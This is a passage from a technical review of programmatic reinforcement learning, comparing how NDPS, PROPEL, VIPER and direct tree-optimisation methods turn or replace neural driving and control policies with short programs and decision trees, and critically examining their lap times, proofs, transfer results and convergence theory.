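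The matching steering program is a single PID controller with no condition. It steers towards track position 0 with the constants 0.97, 0.05 and 49.98. Together the two programs use two of the 29 sensors, and neither measures the road ahead. So the car cannot speed up for a straight or slow down before a bend, which probably explains much of the time it loses.

### How the search works

NDPS measures how far a program e is from the network f over a set H of recorded histories:

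```
distance(e, f) = sum over h in H of || e(h) - f(h) ||
```

The norm is the Euclidean distance between the two actions. Unlike VIPER's loss, the sum is unweighted, so a steering error on a straight counts as much as the same error at the entrance to a hairpin.

The distance between a program's actions and the neural policy's is easier to search on than the reward. Suppose the search raises one constant in a steering program from 0.9 to 1.0. Every action on the recorded histories shifts a little, so the distance does too, and the optimiser can use such small changes to reduce it. The reward for the lap might barely change, or the car might hit a wall at the first bend and lose most of the reward. Computing the distance also needs only the stored histories, whereas computing each reward requires simulating a lap.

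The search runs as follows:

1. Let the network drive a lap, and record the histories and its actions as H.
2. Enumerate templates that the sketch allows, which are programs with blanks for the numbers. Fill in the numbers so that each program imitates the network on H. Race the closest ones and start from the one with the highest reward.
3. Race the current program for a lap, query the network for its action at each point, and add the results to H, as DAgger does.
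4. Generate templates similar to the current program by blanking out its numbers, removing some of its parts and growing new ones from the sketch, shorter ones first.
5. Tune the numbers in each template to minimise the distance on H, and take the closest program.
6. Race it. If the reward has risen, go back to step 3. Otherwise return the previous program.

For step 5, Verma and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the values tried so far and uses it to choose which to try next. The search picks each new program by its distance from the network, but where it starts and when it stops depend on the reward. NDPS therefore returns the best driver it reached before the reward first failed to rise, which may not be the program closest to the network. The search ends after one round without progress, so the starting program matters, and Verma and colleagues found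 the results quite sensitive to it.

They also tried an SMT-based solver for step 5. It searches for constants that make the program match the network, within a fixed error, on as many histories as possible. This did not scale to continuous actions but worked better when there were only two or three actions. On cart-pole it led to a return of 183, compared with 143 with Bayesian optimisation and 198 for the network. One program that NDPS found for cart-pole chooses actions without using the pole's angle. It pushes left if the sum of the cart's recent positions exceeds the pole's angular velocity, and right otherwise.

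### Lap times with and without each part

Verma and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by removing them one at a time and giving each version twelve hours to find a program that completes the race.

| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| NDPS without branches | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Search without a teacher | 2:07.09 | none found |
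| NDPS without added histories | none found | none found |
| NDPS without a sketch | none found | none found |

The search without a teacher took twice as long per lap on the easy track and failed on the hard one, which supports the argument for searching by distance to the neural policy. The version without added histories, which is behaviour cloning, failed on both tracks.

Branches matter much less. Verma and colleagues treat lap times within one second of each other as equal because the starting position varies. By that rule, branches make no difference to lap time on CG-Speedway-1, and on Aalborg they save about six seconds out of 165.

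The program takes 13% longer per lap than the network on the first track and 45% longer on the second. When Verma and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison with 25 random seeds per track, the median lap on Aalborg took 101 seconds for the networks, 111 for trees that VIPER distilled from them and 163 for NDPS programs. The trees copied the networks closely there, so most of the distillation gap comes from the narrower program class or the search through it, rather than from imitation itself.

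### Smoother steering and blocked sensors

The programs are slower than the network but steer more gently. The standard deviation of the steering actions over a race was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the network on CG-Speedway-1, and 0.25 and 0.90 on Aalborg. This statistic measures how widely the actions spread, not how abruptly they change, and a slower car needs less steering anyway. But a plot of part of the race also shows the network's steering jumping about far more than the program's.

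The programs also coped better with faulty sensors. Verma and colleagues randomly blocked the readings for engine speed and track position and measured how far each driver got before crashing:

| Chance of blocking | Network, CG-Speedway-1 | Program, CG-Speedway-1 | Network, Aalborg | Program, Aalborg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 m | 1,976 m | 71 m | 1,477 m |
| 90% | 17 m | 200 m | 20 m | 287 m |

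The programs use only these two sensors, while the network has 27 others, so the choice of sensors should have favoured the network. But the network was never trained on missing readings, so nothing in its training constrained how it responded to them. A network trained with sensors occasionally blocked would have been a fairer comparison.

### What the proofs cover

The network, with three layers of 600 units each, was too large for the neural network verifiers of the time. Verma and colleagues used standard tools to prove two kinds of property about the programs.

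One kind of guarantee limits sudden changes. If the engine speed moves by less than 0.006 in total over six steps, the accelerator program's outputs at two consecutive steps differ by less than 0.49. The pedal runs from 0 to 1, so the guarantee still allows a change of nearly half its range in a single step. The reported guarantee for steering is of the same kind, with a limit of 0.11, but the printed constants do not support it. If the car has held a steady position and then moves sideways by 0.005 in one step, the derivative term of the Aalborg steering program alone changes the output by 49.98 × 0.005, or about 0.25.

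The other kind bounds the outputs over all possible inputs. Acceleration stays between −54.53 and 53.03, and steering between −101.08 and 101.08. The steering bound is easy to check by hand. To reach it, the car must jump from one edge of the track to the other in a single step, which makes the derivative term 99.96; the other two terms add at most 1.12. Since the simulator clips every action to its permitted range, these bounds give no information about how the car behaves, and Verma and colleagues acknowledge that they are not very useful in TORCS.

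Both kinds concern only the program's outputs for given inputs and don't involve the car or the track. They therefore establish much less than the proof that VIPER's tree never loses at toy Pong.

### Do programs drive better on new tracks?

The most influential claim about these programs is that they transfer better to tracks they were not trained on. In the 2018 experiment the contrast is complete:

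| Trained on | Tested on | Network | Program, lap time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | CG track 2 | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:40.57 |
| CG-Speedway-1 | E-Road | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:51.59 |
| Aalborg | Alpine 2 | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:16.68 |
| Aalborg | Ruudskogen | crashed after 3,232 m | 3:19.77 |

One of these crashes was a near miss, since a lap of Ruudskogen is 3,274 metres long.

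The 2019 experiment was larger, with five tracks and 25 seeds. Its programs came from PROPEL, a successor to NDPS that projects repeatedly during training. Each entry gives the median lap time in seconds for the program and then for the network, and "crash" means more than half of the seeds crashed.

| Trained on ↓, tested on → | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
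| G-Track | – | 124 / crash | crash / crash | crash / crash | crash / crash |
| E-Road | 102 / 92 | – | crash / crash | crash / crash | crash / crash |
| Aalborg | 201 / 91 | 228 / crash | – | 217 / crash | crash / crash |
| Ruudskogen | 131 / crash | 135 / crash | crash / crash | – | crash / crash |
| Alpine 2 | 222 / crash | 231 / crash | 184 / crash | crash / crash | – |

The programs finish in 10 of the 20 cases and the networks in 2. This advantage is smaller than in 2018, and the transfer from Aalborg to Alpine 2, which succeeded then, now fails. Verma and colleagues say that the programs' ability to generalise leaves much room for improvement.

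The count also overstates the programs' advantage. Of the networks trained on Ruudskogen, 68% crashed on that same track, as did 92% of those trained on Alpine 2, so the eight cases in the bottom two rows hardly test whether the networks transfer. In the other twelve cases, the programs finish five times and the networks twice. Where both finish, the network is faster, and on G-Track after training on Aalborg it takes less than half the program's time. PROPEL also started from a hand-written PID controller that did not crash on any of the five tracks, though it took between 244 and 403 seconds per lap.

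#### Retraining the networks to drive carefully

All this suggests another explanation, that slow drivers transfer well whether they are programs or networks. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues tested it in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025). They kept DDPG and the 29 sensors but halved a coefficient in the reward so that the network would learn to drive more slowly. They trained 30 networks on G-Track-1 and 15 on Aalborg, then tested those that had learned to complete laps of the track they trained on.

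With the original reward, all three trained networks crashed on the new tracks. With the cautious reward, 76% of the networks that succeeded on G-Track-1 also finished on G-Track-2, and 69% finished on E-Road. All the networks that succeeded on Aalborg also finished on Alpine 2 and Ruudskogen. One of these two transfers was the only one the PROPEL programs failed.

The word "successful" excludes most of the networks, since only 13 of the 30 learned to complete laps of G-Track-1 and only 4 of the 15 learned Aalborg. Counting every training run, about a third produced a driver that transfers from G-Track-1 to either new track, and about a quarter did so from Aalborg. All three NDPS runs in the comparison transferred. For someone who wants a working driver, the training failures are a nuisance rather than a serious obstacle, because a test on the training track identifies them. Distillation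 would not avoid them, because NDPS needs a competent network to imitate. In the 2019 experiment, its programs crashed in exactly the same share of runs as the networks they copied.

Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that NDPS and PROPEL would lose their advantage if they found faster programs for the training track. The 2019 results partly support this. PROPEL also produced decision trees, which were faster than its programs on all five training tracks but finished on new tracks in only 5 of the 20 cases. The trees differ from the programs in other ways too, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Still, the TORCS results no longer give much reason to think a policy transfers better because it is a program. A restrictive sketch can make a driver cautious, but changing the reward can do so too, without accepting a 45% loss against a fast teacher in exchange for readability.

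#### Other tasks, and a better test

The same paper re-examines two more benchmarks. In Karel, a robot moves around a grid. Earlier work had found that programs learned on small grids still worked on grids of 100 by 100 cells, while networks failed. Those networks either took the whole grid as input or had a complex form of memory. A simple network that takes only the neighbouring cells and its last action as input also generalises to the large grids. In a maze, for example, it can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works at any size.

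The results for Parking are less clear. A car must leave a space between two others, and the test spaces are tighter than those in training. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 networks did. On average, however, the networks solved 18% of the test cases and the programs 16%. The 2026 version of the paper, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, states that suitably trained networks match or exceed programs on the three benchmarks, but for Parking this is true only of the average success rate, not of how often a policy solved every test case.

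The 2026 version also distinguishes two conditions for transfer. The policy class must contain a policy that works in the new setting, and the search must be able to find it. In TORCS, both the program class and the network class contain careful drivers, but training a network for speed moves it away from them. Programs should have a lasting advantage only where a network cannot represent the solution or has great difficulty learning it.

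Rajabpour and colleagues propose a maze with wide corridors as an example, because wall-following fails there and finding a short path requires tracking visited cells. They used FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the best versions are kept based on an automatic score. After 21 rounds, FunSearch produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that solves such mazes at any size. The neural policies reached an average return of about 0.1 out of 1. However, the prompt gave the program the full map and the goal's position, although in the task as they describe it, the agent senses only the cells around it. The program also comes from a single run. The experiment shows that a program can express the solution, but it does not compare the two kinds of policy on equal terms.

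*From Black Box to Executable Logic* compares two symbolic policy classes, logic rules and decision trees. In DoorKey, a grid world with a key and a locked door, the logic rules refer to objects and the relations between them, and they transfer to larger grids, while a tree that tests coordinates does not. On low-dimensional continuous control, which has no such relations, decision trees give a better balance between return and size.

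### Later ways of searching for programs

NDPS relies on a sketch made for one kind of controller. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) replaces the sketch with a general language of typed functions, in which every expression is either a number or a truth value. The search tries replacing each part of the current program with every expression of the right type up to a fixed depth. The replacement can contain the old part, so an edit can wrap new code around it, and repeated small edits can build a long program. Twenty rounds at depth 4 take about as many evaluations as one round at depth 5.

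The test task was to swing up a pendulum and balance it, with a small neural network as the teacher and DAgger-style data collection. After four rounds the search had found a program that works:

```
torque = sin(angle) * cos(exp(sign(velocity - 1 + exp(cos(angle))^2)))
```

The paper calls this policy simple and interpretable, but it takes some decoding. The sign is 1 or −1, so the outer functions only return −0.91 or 0.93. The program therefore multiplies sin(angle) by one of these two constants, depending on the velocity and angle. The search had no suitable constants available, so it built them from a cosine and an exponential. By round 56 the program had grown to 121 tokens (function calls and arguments), which made it harder to read. It resembled the network more closely but performed only slightly better.

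Language models can now supply the program structure that used to come from a sketch or blind enumeration. In *Iterative Policy Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis* (2026), a language model writes code that sets the form of the policy, and a separate step fits the code's numerical parameters to demonstrations. This resembles NDPS, except that the language model replaces the person who wrote the sketch. *Program Distillation* (2026) differs more from NDPS because the language model proposes and revises code that captures its own ability rather than that of a trained control network.

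*From Black Box to Executable Logic* starts from a trained network and rewrites it as a short program in the logic language Prolog, with a certified limit on the lost return. As a next step, it suggests that a language model could draft the rules, with only those drafts kept that raise the return under exact evaluation. Exact evaluation is feasible only on small tasks, so for a racing car each draft would have to be tested in simulated laps.

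## Alternating neural training and projection

NDPS and VIPER each project a finished network once and don't retrain it afterward. Because the network is trained without regard to what a short program can express, even the nearest program may lose much of the return. Verma and colleagues proposed PROPEL in 2019 to address this. It trains a network as a correction to the current program, projects the corrected policy back onto programs, and repeats from the new program.

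### The loop

In each round the car follows the sum of a program π and a neural network f:

```
h(s) = π(s) + λ f(s)
```

The weight λ is a constant below 1 that keeps the correction small. If the program steers 0.10 at the entrance to a bend, the network outputs 0.40 and λ is 0.25, then the car steers 0.20. The loop runs as follows:

1. Start from a program π, which can be hand-written or the projection of a trained network.
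2. Add a freshly initialised network f, and hold π fixed.
3. Train f by policy gradient, which estimates from sampled runs how each weight affects the cost J of the sum, and changes the weights to reduce it.
4. Project h onto the program class with DAgger, using h as the teacher.
5. Make the result the new π and return to step 2.

Programs with if-conditions cannot supply a gradient, but only the network needs one. Step 4 can use NDPS's search to find programs or CART to fit trees. It can also reuse the states from earlier rounds, since labelling them with the new h requires no further driving.

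NDPS and VIPER stop after projecting a trained network, and Verma and colleagues call them degenerate versions of PROPEL. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* says that PROPEL differs by keeping its network from drifting too far, during training, from what a program can express.

### Why the nearest program may not be the best

A made-up task with two states shows what repetition can add. The ideal action is 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and errors in the first state cost ten times as much:

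```
J(x, y) = 10 (x - 1)² + y²
```

A network can output (1, 0), which has zero loss. A program must give the same action in both states. The program nearest to the network outputs 0.5, with a loss of 2.75, but the best program outputs 0.91, with a loss of 0.91. The table shows the loop starting from the nearest program, with one gradient step of size 0.05 per round.

| Round | Policy before projection | Program's action | Cost |
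|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot projection | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| 1 | (1.00, 0.45) | 0.73 | 1.28 |
| 2 | (1.00, 0.65) | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 3 | (1.00, 0.74) | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Limit | (1.00, 0.82) | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The projection still treats both states alike, but the gradient step moves the policy much further in the state where errors greatly reduce the return.

A single projection would find 0.91 if it weighted the first state ten times as heavily, in the style of VIPER. But VIPER takes its weights from the teacher's Q-function, which assumes the teacher takes over after each mistake. PROPEL estimates costs while a policy close to the current program is in control, so its gradient reflects how well the program itself would recover.

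### Mirror descent and Bregman divergence

The toy example uses projected gradient descent, which takes a step downhill and then moves to the nearest allowed point. Mirror descent generalises this by allowing other meanings of "nearest". One chooses a smooth, bowl-shaped function R and measures distance with its Bregman divergence:

```
D(u, v) = R(u) - R(v) - <∇R(v), u - v>
```

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. Geometrically, D(u, v) is the height of R at u above the tangent to R at v. This height is zero at u = v and positive elsewhere because R curves upwards everywhere.

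If R is half the squared norm, its gradient at v is v itself, and the divergence is half the squared distance:

```
D(u, v) = ½||u||² - ½||v||² - <v, u - v>
        = ½||u||² - <v, u> + ½||v||²
        = ½||u - v||²
```

For policies that give a probability to each action, another choice is negative entropy, R(p) = Σ p log p. Its gradient has the entries log q + 1 at a point q, so

```
D(p, q) = Σ p log p - Σ q log q - Σ (log q + 1)(p - q)
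        = Σ p log(p/q) - Σ p + Σ q
        = Σ p log(p/q)
```

The last step holds because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. The result is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, which is not symmetric. Between the action probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), it is 0.51 in one direction and 0.37 in the other, while half the squared distance is 0.16 in both.

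R also determines the gradient step, which has size η:

```
general rule:        ∇R(h) = ∇R(π) - η ∇J(π)
half squared norm:   h = π - η ∇J(π)
negative entropy:    h proportional to π × exp(-η ∇J(π))
```

Mirror descent with the squared norm adds a correction to each action, while negative entropy multiplies each action's probability by a factor. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that, for small tasks with a table of action probabilities, mirror descent with negative entropy is the same algorithm as the natural policy gradient. Verma and colleagues mainly use the squared norm, which suits continuous actions such as steering.

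To apply this to programs, they treat a policy as a point with one coordinate for every state. A program and a network are then points in the same space despite their different representations, so the distance between them is well defined.

### The regret bound

Let π* be the best program in the class. The regret is the average cost of the programs from T rounds, minus the cost of π*. Verma and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size,

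```
expected regret ≤ constant × ( σ √(1/T + ε) + β )
```

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gradient estimate, which measures sampling noise, and β is the estimate's bias. The projection error ε is the largest distance between the program that the search returns and the true nearest program. If the constant and σ are both 1, β is 0 and ε is 0.01, the bound is 0.33 after 10 rounds and 0.14 after 100, and it never falls below 0.1. This is because more rounds reduce only the first term under the root, and reducing the second requires a better search.

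Small projection errors do not add up to a large one over 100 rounds, because each round computes its gradient at the current program. In the toy example, every round removes 55% of the remaining distance to the best action. If every projection also came out 0.05 too low, the program would settle 0.09 below the best action, instead of 5 below it after 100 rounds. At that distance, each round's correction is 55% of 0.09, or about 0.05, which cancels the projection error.

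The general proof tracks the divergence between the current program and π*. An exact projection onto a convex class cannot increase this divergence, because π* belongs to the class. An inexact projection increases it by at most an amount proportional to ε. Over T rounds these increases total at most a multiple of Tε, so their average is at most a multiple of ε. The bound also divides these increases by the step size, so with tiny steps the projection errors would outweigh the progress. This is a good reason to train the network for many steps before each projection, as PROPEL does.

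Even if all its assumptions hold, the guarantee compares PROPEL with the best program in the class, not with a network, so it does not bound the distillation gap when the class is too narrow. It also applies to the average performance over all rounds, whereas PROPEL returns the last program.

A second version of the bound covers the practical algorithm, which trains only the correction f. It replaces σ with λσ and β with λ²L², where L measures how quickly the gradient changes. The simplified statement of this bound omits a term from the proof that grows in proportion to 1/λ. Without that term, the bound falls to zero as λ does, even though at λ = 0 the correction vanishes and the program never improves. The idea that a small λ trades noise for bias is still sound, but the simplified formula shouldn't be used to choose λ.

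### Testing the assumptions

The proof requires the cost to be convex in policy space, so a policy halfway between two others can't have a higher cost than their average. Reinforcement learning problems often violate this condition. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 only if it makes the right choice in two successive states. A policy that always chooses correctly earns 1 and one that never does earns 0, for an average of 0.5. The policy halfway between them chooses correctly with probability 0.5 each time, so its expected reward is only 0.25.

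Agarwal and colleagues prove that convexity can fail even in a small deterministic task. Bhandari and Russo (2019) also note in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* that simple control problems lead to non-convex optimisation. In his thesis, *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma (2021) concedes that convexity may be impossible to verify and that without it one can construct examples that violate the guarantees. He still believes that convexity usually holds for reasonably expressive program classes, but this is hard to accept when it can fail in a two-step task.

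A property weaker than convexity might partly replace it. Bhandari and Russo identify conditions under which gradient descent on a non-convex cost does not stop at a poor policy. Agarwal and colleagues prove a related result, called gradient domination, that a policy is close to optimal if no small change would improve it much and it visits the states an optimal policy would visit. But this result assumes that the policy can change freely in every state, which a short program cannot do. It may explain why the neural training works, but it doesn't repair the proof for the projection step.

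The program class must also be convex, but classes of short programs are not. The average of two programs with different conditions generally needs the conditions of both, so repeated averaging soon produces programs too long for the class. Verma and colleagues note that allowing random mixtures of programs makes the class convex. However, the search in their experiments returns a single program, and a mixture of dozens would be much harder to read. Without a convex class, even an exact projection can move the policy away from π*, and the argument about projection errors no longer holds.

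Finally, ε has to be small, and the experiments do not measure it. Measuring it would require knowing the true nearest program, which is what the search is trying to find. Verma and colleagues estimate how many runs DAgger needs for a given ε. For a task of 200 steps and ε = 0.01, their formula gives tens of thousands of runs per round, ignoring constant factors. The estimate assumes that the policy is differentiable in its parameters. A reviewer of their paper doubted that this is safe to assume for programs, and the switching conditions in the racing programs violate it.

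The theory is therefore best read as an explanation of how the loop could work, and whether it does has to be judged from the experiments.

### Five tracks and 25 seeds

The five-track experiment that tested transfer also compared the methods on their training tracks. The DDPG networks trained for 600 episodes. Two other policy-gradient methods, PPO and TRPO, never learned to complete the tracks. PROPEL started from the slow hand-written controller. Each entry gives the median lap time in seconds over 25 seeds, with the share of seeds that crashed in brackets. "Crash" means that more than half of the seeds crashed.

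| Track | Hand-written start | Network | One-shot program (NDPS) | One-shot tree (VIPER) | PROPEL program | PROPEL tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 313 (0%) | 79 (24%) | 108 (24%) | 84 (24%) | 94 (4%) | 78 (4%) |
| E-Road | 323 (0%) | 90 (28%) | 127 (28%) | 88 (28%) | 119 (4%) | 79 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 244 (0%) | 101 (40%) | 163 (40%) | 111 (40%) | 147 (12%) | 110 (16%) |
| Ruudskogen | 340 (0%) | crash (68%) | crash (68%) | crash (68%) | 125 (16%) | 119 (24%) |
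| Alpine 2 | 403 (0%) | crash (92%) | crash (92%) | crash (92%) | 257 (16%) | 236 (36%) |

The largest difference is in reliability. The one-shot students crash exactly as often as their teachers. On Alpine 2, 23 of the 25 networks crash, compared with 4 of PROPEL's programs. PROPEL also crashed far less often than DDPG during training, but the method does not rule out crashes. A later variant by Anderson and colleagues does, by projecting onto provably safe policies.

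The networks are still faster than PROPEL's programs on the three tracks that the networks usually complete. The programs take 19% longer per lap on G-Track, 33% longer on E-Road and 46% longer on Aalborg. The trees match the networks on G-Track, beat them by about 10 seconds on E-Road and take 9% longer on Aalborg.

Verma and colleagues count a crash as an infinite lap time, so crashes raise these medians. On Aalborg, 15 of the 25 networks finish. The median of all 25 is the 13th fastest time, so the 101 seconds belong to the third slowest finisher, and a typical finisher is faster. For PROPEL's programs, the median is the 13th fastest of 22 finishers. Some of the improvement from 163 seconds to 147 could therefore come from fewer crashes, without any individual program driving faster.

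PROPEL's published accelerator program has the same form as the one from NDPS, with a central strip 11 times as wide and slightly different constants. Repeated projection did not produce a new kind of program here, which is unsurprising because the language still has PID controllers and conditions. Z3 proved a smoothness property like the earlier one in 0.49 seconds. If the engine speed changes by less than 0.003 in total over the recent readings, two consecutive accelerator outputs differ by less than 0.63.

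#### Two smaller tasks

One reviewer of Verma et al.'s paper thought a single demanding environment was too little evidence. The paper's appendix adds two classic control tasks, again with 25 seeds.

| Policy | Mountain car | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written start | 0.6 | −875.5 |
| Network (DDPG) | 97.2 | −132.7 |
| One-shot program | 67.0 | −435.7 |
| One-shot tree | 64.9 | −394.1 |
| PROPEL program | 95.6 | −187.7 |
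| PROPEL tree | 96.6 | −139.1 |

In one respect, these results are better evidence for the loop than the races are, because the networks learn both tasks well. The one-shot students therefore have good teachers, but they still lose about 30 points on mountain car, while PROPEL loses 1 or 2. PROPEL's hand-written controller scores close to zero on mountain car, so the gain does not come from starting with a competent policy.

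However, the one-shot scores look surprisingly low. Kohler and colleagues found that students almost always matched their teachers on classic control tasks, and the Voronoi rules of Deproost and colleagues lost only about 3 points on mountain car. The set-ups differ, but a better one-shot method might have closed much of the gap without repetition.

### What the starting point contributes

In every experiment above, PROPEL had a hand-written controller that the one-shot methods lacked. Another reviewer asked whether PROPEL could instead start from a DDPG network and improve on it. The published paper includes this test for the races:

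| Track | PROPEL program, neural start | PROPEL tree, neural start |
|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 98 (12%) | 78 (16%) |
| E-Road | 108 (8%) | 85 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 140 (48%) | crash (56%) |
| Ruudskogen | crash (68%) | crash (68%) |
| Alpine 2 | crash (92%) | crash (92%) |

Repetition does not measurably improve reliability on the two hardest tracks, where the crash rates equal those of the original networks. On Aalborg, the crash rates are higher than the networks' 40%. PROPEL's large advantage on these tracks therefore depends on the hand-written starting policy.

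On G-Track and E-Road, the loop does help without the hand-written start. It cuts the programs' crash rate from 24% to 12% on G-Track and from 28% to 8% on E-Road, and lap times also improve on those of NDPS. On Aalborg, 12 of the 25 programs crash, so the median lap time of 140 seconds is that of the slowest of the 13 finishers, yet it is still below the median of 147 seconds with the hand-written start. Programs derived from a network seem to be faster when they finish, but they crash more often than those derived from the cautious hand-written controller.

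This dependence on the starting point is also evidence against the convexity assumption. With a convex cost and a convex class, the starting point would affect how many rounds PROPEL needs but not its final result, apart from the errors in the bound. Too few rounds or very noisy gradients could also explain the difference, but one would expect a program to get stuck near a bad driver if the problem is non-convex.

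The controller probably helps by steadying the neural training. PROPEL's update step builds on a method from *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Verma and colleagues, 2019), which mixes a network with a fixed controller and never projects the result. If the controller has weight w and the network 1 − w, the policy variance caused by gradient noise is multiplied by (1 − w)², so equal weights reduce it to a quarter. Mixing also biases the policy towards the controller, and after training this bias can be as large as w times the controller's distance from the optimal policy. Cheng and colleagues therefore adjust the weight at every step, relying more on the controller when the network's predictions of future reward have just been wrong.

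In TORCS, this mixture performed better than either DDPG or the controller alone, and its results varied much less between seeds than DDPG's. Much of PROPEL's reliability could therefore come from training a network around a controller that already stays on the road. Projection may also help by replacing the controller each round, so that PROPEL's reference program improves during training, whereas a fixed controller keeps pulling the policy towards its own slow driving. Median lap times kept falling over successive rounds, but each round also added more neural training.

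The five-track table cannot show how much of PROPEL's improvement comes from projecting repeatedly, because the one-shot baselines imitate networks trained without the hand-written controller. To separate the effect of repeated projection from that of training with the controller, one would train a network around the controller for as long as PROPEL trains in total, project the sum of network and controller once, and compare the resulting program with PROPEL's. Verma and colleagues do not report this comparison.

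## Learning trees and programs without a neural teacher

PROPEL still trains a network in every round. Several research groups think this step is unnecessary or even harmful, and they search the class of symbolic policies directly for the one with the highest return. Whether direct search helps depends on what causes the distillation gap.

### Two parts of the distillation gap

Suppose a network earns a return of 100, the best tree of depth 3 earns 95, and the tree that distillation finds earns 80. The gap of 20 has two parts:

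```
100 - 95 =  5   cost of the class: no tree of depth 3 does better
 95 - 80 = 15   projection loss: distillation missed the better tree
```

Only a larger class can reduce the first part, while a better distance or a better search can reduce the second. If the best tree earned 82, the parts would be 18 and 2, so a better algorithm could gain at most 2.

Distillation reveals only the network's return of 100 and the distilled tree's return of 80. It searches for the tree closest to the network, so even a perfect search would not show how much return other trees could achieve. Finding the tree with a return of 95 takes a method that optimises return within the class. If that method stops short, at a tree with a return of 92, then restricting the policy to the class loses at most 8 and the projection loses at least 12. Determining both losses exactly requires a proof that no better tree exists.

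Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, used OMDT, a method that needs a complete description of a finite task, including every state, transition probability and reward. On 7 of 13 tasks, OMDT proved within two hours that its depth-3 tree was the best possible at that depth. For comparison, Vos and Verwer ran VIPER with the exact optimal policy as its teacher. On the scale below, the optimal policy earns 1 and random actions earn 0.

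| Task | Best tree | VIPER tree | Cost of the class | Projection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 3D navigation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Inventory management | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic lights | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| XOR | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.66 |

Distillation loses almost nothing on the first four tasks. The large loss on XOR probably comes from CART rather than from imitation, since a small tree can copy the teacher there. The right action depends on two features jointly, so no single split looks useful and CART misses that tree. A better tree-fitting algorithm could find it with the same teacher.

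The frozen lake task, in which an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes, provides stronger evidence against using a teacher. On a 12 × 12 grid, OMDT's tree scored 0.68 and VIPER's scored 0.19. VIPER's teacher often walks through the right side of the grid, so VIPER used some of its tree's leaves to copy the teacher's actions there. But the tree never reaches that side, and it had too few remaining leaves to avoid holes on the left.

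*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives an even simpler example. In a small maze, the optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average, and representing it requires a tree of depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps. It avoids a staircase-shaped corner and acts badly when it occasionally slips into that corner. A student that copies the optimal policy also has to learn how to act there.

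### Optimising a tree when the dynamics are known

OMDT poses the whole task as one mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver has to settle yes-or-no variables for every state, so large tasks overwhelm it. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, break the problem into rounds. Their class is the same, trees of depth 3 or 4 that test one feature per node. Each round has two steps:

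1. Compute the Q-function of the current tree from the known dynamics.
2. Find the tree π that maximises the sum below, where d(s) is a weight for each state.

```
sum over states s of  d(s) × Q_current( s, π(s) )
```

This resembles VIPER's loss, except that the Q-function assumes that the current tree, not a teacher, stays in control after a mistake.

Step 2 uses branch and bound, which divides the set of possible trees into regions and discards whole regions. SPOT computes an upper bound on the value of any tree in a region by choosing the best tree for each state separately. Suppose all trees in a region send two states to the same leaf. Going left is worth 10 in the first state and 4 in the second, and going right is worth 0 and 6. The bound is 10 + 6 = 16, although a single tree can achieve at most 14 because both states must share an action. If SPOT already has a tree worth 17, it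 can discard the region. SPOT divides regions only along the variables that describe the tree, and their number does not grow with the number of states. On a model of the FireWire protocol with 4,093 states, one such optimisation took a commercial solver 11,528 seconds and SPOT 16 seconds on ten processor cores.

The returns are less clear-cut. With an hour per task and depth 3, SPOT beat OMDT on five of nine tasks, the largest of which had 7,958 states. When it started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, it did better on five tasks, the same on one and worse on three. The return on FireWire rose from 0.05 to 0.64, but on a pursuit task it fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Some of the reported percentages mean little, such as a 506% gain on one network protocol, where the return rose from 0.0005 to 0.0029.

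SPOT is guaranteed to reach the optimum only if some tree in the class is an optimal policy for the task. The experiments also set every state weight d(s) to 1, so a state the tree never visits counts as much as one it visits constantly. This can waste leaves in the same way that Xiong and colleagues criticise in imitation learning.

They did not test any distilled students. The closest evidence comes from OMDT, which beat or matched VIPER on 11 of 13 tasks after two hours but lost on tic-tac-toe, by 0.43 to 0.80. SPOT's scores cannot be compared with those of distilled students, because OMDT's scores on the shared tasks differ considerably between the two papers.

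### Learning the structure of a program by gradient

Most tasks come with a simulator instead of a table of transition probabilities. Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, therefore train programs by policy gradient. Their method, π-PRL, uses a small language:

```
E = C,   or:  if B then C else E
B = a linear inequality in the state variables
C = a linear formula, a PID controller, or a weighted mix of given skills
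```

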